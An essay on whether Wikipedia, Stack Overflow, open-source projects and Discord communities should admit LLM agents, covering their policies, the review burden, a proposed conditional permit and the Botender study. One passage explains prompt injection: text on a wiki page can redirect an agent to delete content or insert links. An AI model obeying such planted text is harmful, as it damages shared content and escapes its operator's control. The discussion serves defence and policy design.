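Most of these rules are about text, so an LLM agent has to follow them as well as any rules about bots. The last column of the table is an inference from both sets of rules.

| Community | Text from a language model | What an LLM agent could still do |
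|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Banned in articles, with two exceptions | Approved tasks that involve no new prose |
| Stack Overflow | Banned, including rewording | Help find spam, without posting |
| MathOverflow | More acceptable for polishing, if disclosed | Very little by itself, since a person must supply the content |
| Reddit | Each forum decides | Post with an App label where moderators allow it |
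| Hachyderm | No separate rule in its bot policy | Post after verification, with the bot mark |

Wikipedia also prohibits generative AI in talk page discussions, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, an account of a training programme for new editors. An agent permitted to repair citations therefore could not use its model to answer questions about the repairs. Its operator would have to answer them, as already expected under the bot policy.

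### What open-source projects decided

Open-source software projects face a similar choice, and many have recently written policies on AI contributions. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop code. They found policies in 245 of them, added those of 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and classified all 281 by hand. Two of the researchers independently classified the same 30 policies on six questions and agreed on 162 of the 180 answers.

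| What the policy provides | Policies | Share of 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 234 | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code contributions | 42 | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 189 | 67.3% |
| Requires disclosure of AI use | 137 | 48.8% |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | 122 | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI in communication | 78 | 27.8% |

Hora and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents "remain largely forbidden" even though AI help is usually welcome. Requirements for human involvement support this conclusion better than explicit bans do. Two thirds of the policies call for a person to understand, review or test the contribution, which rules out an agent working alone, and only three permit full automation. Explicit bans would not support the conclusion by themselves, because only 26 policies, about 9%, have one.

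The percentages describe only projects that have a policy. The search found no policy in nearly 88% of the 2,000 projects, and their maintainers may be more relaxed or may not have had a problem yet. The study also doesn't test whether contributors obey the policies.

Some projects have practical measures that other communities could copy. Kilo Code asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests (proposed code changes) open at a time. Vitest labels a contribution "maybe automated" if it seems to involve no person, and closes it after three days unless "a real person responds". This means the maintainers don't have to prove that an agent wrote the contribution. Requests, a popular Python library, bans accounts for bot-like behaviour "whether they belong to a human or not".

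Wikipedia's editors have good reason to be stricter than most of these projects. A Wikipedia edit normally goes live at once, while a pull request has no effect until a maintainer accepts it. Automated tests can also catch some mistakes in code before it is accepted, but no test can establish whether a paragraph about a medieval king is true. The maintainers are also less tolerant of AI that writes to people than of AI that writes code. Twice as many policies forbid AI in communication as permit it, and some of the projects that forbid it welcome AI-written code.

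### The case for keeping agents out

Much of the argument for exclusion concerns reviewers' time. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract in which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others need not "clean up after them". That effort used to limit the number of bad contributions. Someone who spent two hours writing a section could produce only a few a week, and the time spent suggested that they cared about the result. An agent can write the section in a minute, but a reviewer still needs perhaps a quarter of an hour to check it. 404 Media reported that by early 2026, more and more reports to administrators were about language models, and editors felt overwhelmed.

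Machine-written text is also slow to check because its citations can look right. A model may cite a real article for a plausible claim that the article doesn't support. A reviewer who only clicks the link will see nothing wrong. In January 2026, Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new editors, warned against pasting in chatbot text for this reason. Even using a model for light editing carries some of this risk. Wikipedia's guideline cautions that a model can go beyond its instructions and change a sentence so that its source no longer supports it.

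Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that AI would not edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough". This objection weakens as models improve. If an agent's citations became more reliable than an average volunteer's, a community that objected only to errors should let it in.

Other objections would remain after that improvement. Barkeep49, an experienced editor whom Adair interviewed, said that it matters to Wikipedians "that our content be written by humans", and hoped that readers would come to see the advantages. People may reasonably want a place where they write, argue and learn from one another, even if software could do the writing faster. A chess club doesn't have to admit a computer just because it plays better than the members. This comparison fits Wikipedia less well than a discussion forum, because hundreds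 of millions of readers depend on the encyclopedia, and most of them never meet its editors and want accurate articles whoever writes them.

Another argument against admitting these agents is that they are redundant, since anyone who wants a model's answer can ask the model. Pages that people researched independently give readers something to compare that answer with, and a page is less useful for this if the same model wrote it. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* raises a concern about the models themselves, citing Rice University research that found their quality or diversity declines when they are trained repeatedly on AI-generated data without enough fresh real data.

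### Stack Overflow's own AI answers

The company behind Stack Overflow offers AI answers, although the site's members may not post them. Stack Overflow (2025) announced on 2 December that AI Assist, a chat tool it had been testing since June, was fully integrated into the site. Members voted the announcement down to a score of −363.

Critics compared the tool with the reasons for the ban, which Stack Overflow's *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence* sets out:

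- People who ask questions expect an answer that a human has written and vetted.
- If they wanted an AI answer, they may already have got one elsewhere.
- AI tools can't cite their sources to the network's standard.

The complaint is strongest on the first point, because the company now presents machine-written answers to the same people. On the third, Stack Overflow's *AI for Developers, by Developers* describes AI Assist as prioritizing content the community has verified. That may make its sources better than an ordinary chatbot's, but it doesn't put a person's judgment behind each answer. The second reason becomes stronger, because if everyone on the site can already ask AI Assist, a member who pastes in a chatbot's answer contributes even less.

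The company can also point out that AI Assist's answers appear in an openly automated chat, not among members' answers, where they could earn votes and points for somebody who didn't write them. This difference makes the two rules compatible, but it doesn't settle whether the arrangement is fair to the volunteers whose answers the tool draws on. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (2026), which followed contributors' reactions to the company's AI announcements, identifies attribution and compensation among the main difficulties, along with trust, autonomy and representation.

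The network has also experimented with a form of admission. DevClass describes a test in which AI-generated answers stayed hidden until users had verified them. This made readers less likely to see a false answer, but it did little about the shortage of volunteers' time because volunteers had to do the checking.

### The case for admitting them with approval

Language models can do work that volunteers want done. The 16 Wikipedia editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* had used them to find sources, copyedit, format articles and write code. Experienced editors contributed in more ways with the models' help and generally got positive responses. New editors found it easier to start with the models, but then had to judge text against rules they had not yet learned, and other editors often rejected the result.

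The study provides little evidence of how common either experience is in the whole community, because it covered only 16 editors, all of whom had chosen to use language models. It does suggest first admitting agents whose operators have years of editing experience, since they can recognise when an agent has misunderstood a policy. A newcomer may not notice until somebody complains.

Supporters of admission also argue that bans encourage concealment. According to The Slop, an AI-written news site, GreenLipstickLesbian, who opposed Wikipedia's guideline, objected that it gives people a reason to lie about using AI.

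A simple calculation shows when approval would make honesty worthwhile. Let *V* be the value of an agent's work to its operator, *a* the chance that reviewers approve it, *c* the cost of applying, and *d* the chance that editors catch an agent that runs without permission. If an operator who applies accepts the decision, and one who hides gets nothing once caught, applying is the better choice when:

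*aV* − *c* > (1 − *d*)*V*

Under a complete ban, no application is approved, so operators do better by hiding their agents unless detection is certain. If reviewers instead approve 80% of applications and editors catch 30% of hidden agents, operators do better by applying if the burden of doing so is less than a tenth of what the work is worth to them. A long and demanding procedure could easily exceed that. The calculation leaves out conscience and reputation, which keep many people honest even when they would gain by cheating. But it suggests that a community which wants operators to come forward needs both a manageable application and a real risk of getting caught.

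Allowing AI use does not by itself lead people to disclose it accurately. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, allowed AI-assisted posts if authors disclosed the help. Some people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary disclosures. Others posted low-effort machine-written text and claimed they had edited it substantially. In July 2026, the moderators dropped manual disclosure and began testing automatic labels based on scores from Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. They had found it remarkably accurate in their own moderation, unlike the detectors that Stack Exchange tested in 2023.

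Disclosure also fails if people expect the label to count against them, because they will be reluctant to use it however easy it is. In a dispute over a labelling rule among Haskell programmers, Moritz (2026) objected that if the project disapproved of AI-assisted work even when it met every requirement, the label would show both where a contribution came from and that the project did not regard it as fully acceptable.

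### Judging only the result

A third possibility is to judge only the quality of a contribution and the behaviour of the account, however the contribution was produced. The company that runs Stack Exchange tried something close to this in 2023, with the instruction that set off the moderators' strike. A member summarised the instruction in *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts* as allowing AI-generated posts that met the usual standards.

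Debian, a volunteer project that produces a computer operating system, debated the same question in 2026. One proposal in Debian's *General Resolution* argued for exclusion because of concerns about quality. According to the proposal, each software package in Debian is unique and packaging conventions have changed over the years, so a model mixes practices from different periods. An experienced contributor might find the result useful, but a new one would not know how to fix it. *Add AI policy* describes the policy Debian adopted instead, which holds AI-assisted work to the same standards as all other work and leaves the contributor fully responsible.

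A major advantage of this approach is that nobody has to guess who or what wrote a text, so nobody is punished for writing like a chatbot. It also treats careless people and careless agents alike. But it deprives reviewers of information that could save them time. Suppose people make 900 edits with an error rate of 2%, and agents make 100 with an error rate of 10%. That makes 28 bad edits, ten of them by agents. A reviewer with time to check 100 edits would find ten bad ones by checking all the agents' edits, but only about three by checking 100 at random.

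Quality standards also do not limit the volume of contributions. Reviewers must read a contribution to know that it is bad, so they have to read a thousand poor ones even if they refuse them all. The approach therefore suits Debian, where work can wait until someone has checked it, better than Wikipedia, where readers see an edit before reviewers do. It also does not satisfy members who want their community to be human.

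For article text, excluding agents built on language models looks like the better choice for Wikipedia at present, mainly because checking their work is so slow. The case for exclusion is much weaker for narrow jobs that involve no prose and have answers a reviewer can confirm quickly. Those are also the jobs that existing bot rules handle best.

### Does approval by task fit an LLM agent?

Wikipedia's procedure for approving bots depends on a description of the task, a program that carries it out, and a trial. Reviewers can learn less from each of these about what an agent built on a language model will do.

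If an agent's description is vague, reviewers can't make up for it by reading the program, as they can with a script. The program consists of a language model, some instructions and the software that connects them to the site, and the model is far too large for anyone to read.

The trial tests only one model. If the operator later switches to a newer or cheaper one, the earlier edits are weak evidence of how the agent will behave. The operator may have no choice about switching, because the company that supplies the model can withdraw the old version.

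Text that an agent reads can also redirect it, which is known as prompt injection. This works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the content of a web page both as text. Software maintainers have tried this openly. Hora and colleagues quote the contribution guide of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, which tells autonomous agents to stop and remove the project from their list of targets. A vandal could use the same technique to tell an agent to delete a paragraph or insert a link.

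Hostile instructions are a particular problem on a wiki, where anyone can edit the pages that the agent reads. An ordinary trial will probably not reveal the problem, because the trial pages are unlikely to contain such instructions. Fault rates estimated from a random sample of pages don't measure the risk either, because an attacker chooses the page and can keep adjusting the text until the attack works.

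### A conditional permit

A community could address some of these problems by granting a permit with stricter conditions than an ordinary bot's. Suppose an operator wants an agent to add missing authors and publication dates to Wikipedia citations, without writing any article prose. The agent would open each cited web page and find the details there. Scripts struggle with this because websites present dates differently, but a person can usually check the result in about two minutes.

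| Condition | What it could mean here |
|---|---|
| One narrow task | The software around the model rejects any edit outside the author and date fields |
| Named operator | A person answers questions from their own account within three days, or the permit pauses |
| Fixed model version | The user page gives the exact model and instructions, and changing either suspends the permit |
| Volume cap | 20 edits a day across all of the operator's agents |
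| Stop control | The software checks a public control page before every edit |
| Renewed trials | 50 randomly chosen edits after any change, and every six months |

The first condition does the most to limit the damage. A model may misinterpret the instruction "change only dates", or a hostile page may override it. A few lines of ordinary code can compare the page before and after the edit and block any change other than to a date, regardless of what the model does. A hostile page could still make the agent enter a false date, but not delete a paragraph. Reviewers could also read this code, as they do with a script.

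Trials alone would leave considerable uncertainty about the agent's error rate. By the calculation used earlier for bot trials, 50 correct edits are compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%. At 20 edits a day, the agent would make about 3,650 edits in six months, of which about 210 would be bad at that rate. Checking a random tenth of the edits as they appear would give a better estimate. If all 365 were correct, the highest plausible error rate would fall to about 0.8%. The checks would take about 12 hours in total, at two minutes each. The operator could do most of them and publish the results, leaving reviewers to repeat a few.

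Renewed trials need hand-picked test cases as well as random ones. Reviewers could keep every page that has caused trouble, along with some deliberately hostile pages, and run the agent on all of them whenever its model changes.

### Botender

Some communities have tried writing and testing an agent's instructions together. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for servers on Discord, a chat platform. Members propose a task in plain English by stating when the bot should respond and what it should do. Others can edit the proposal, see how the bot would behave and vote on whether to adopt it. By default, a proposal needs three votes in favour.

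Botender's main innovation is the way it chooses test cases. Most people who write instructions for a model have one situation in mind and overlook others. The system therefore looks for three weaknesses: ambiguous wording, wording that is too narrow, and possible side effects on the community. For each, it works roughly as follows:

1. A language model picks out a phrase in the instructions that may cause trouble, such as "inappropriate language".
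2. It invents a message that would expose the problem.
3. The bot responds to the message.
4. Another step checks whether the response really illustrates the problem, and discards the case if it doesn't.

The system then shows members five of the remaining cases. When someone changes the instructions, it reruns all the saved cases so that a new correction doesn't undo an earlier one without anyone noticing.

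Kuo and colleagues first tested Botender's cases with 90 people with experience of online communities. Each person reviewed one of nine sets of bot instructions, using five cases from Botender and five ordinary test cases, without knowing which were which. Most found that Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the instructions. When they rated cases individually, Botender's averaged 4.1 for revealing improvements, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary cases, and 3.9 for exposing possible disagreements, compared with 3.2.

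In a second study, 31 members of six Discord servers used the system for five days. They made 137 proposals, saved 800 test cases and put 69 tasks into use. The tasks ranged from giving directions to a laboratory to calming angry members in the manner of an old cowboy. Members made about 59% of edits to proposals in response to a specific case and 37% in response to a general concern. One group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting" bot after seeing that its replies dismissed people's feelings, a problem that a written description can fail to show.

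Thirty of the 31 participants wanted to keep using Botender, but this is only modest evidence that the method would work elsewhere. Kuo and colleagues paid each of them $100 and required a minimum amount of activity, so the number of proposals does not show how much members would do unprompted. They also did not measure how often the live bots made mistakes. On the largest server, three votes could decide how a bot treated 429 people, and members outside the study had no part in designing the bot.

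The bots were also much simpler than the agents that have troubled Wikipedia. Each read one message and posted at most one reply, with no memory of the conversation. Botender doesn't check for conflicts between tasks, such as the one that led Mathbot and FrescoBot to undo each other's edits for two years. Its saved cases would still be useful for a conditional permit, because a community could rerun them after every change of model and focus on the answers that had changed.

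### Where a permit would still fail

Editors could not easily verify which model version an agent uses, because they see only its edits. An operator who quietly switched to a cheaper model might escape notice until the error rate rose. A signed statement from the model's supplier could help, though not with freely downloadable models.

The cap and the trials also apply to each operator separately. If 50 operators use the same model, their agents may all misread the same kind of web page, and each could pass its trial because that kind of page is rare. To notice the pattern, reviewers would have to compare errors across permits, which Wikipedia's task-by-task procedure doesn't require.

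Someone also has to review the agents' edits. A hundred permits, each with a 50-edit trial twice a year, would produce 10,000 edits to check. At two minutes each, that is about 330 hours of work a year, not counting time spent discussing applications. The Bot Approvals Group might manage ten permits comfortably but not a hundred. A wiki with one part-time moderator couldn't manage any, and would do better to refuse all agents.

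The permit would also fail to satisfy operators like Bryan Jacobs, who wanted his agent to choose its own subjects and write articles. A task narrow enough to test leaves out most of what attracts people to agents. These operators would still have to choose, as they do under a ban, between giving up the idea and running the agent without telling anyone.
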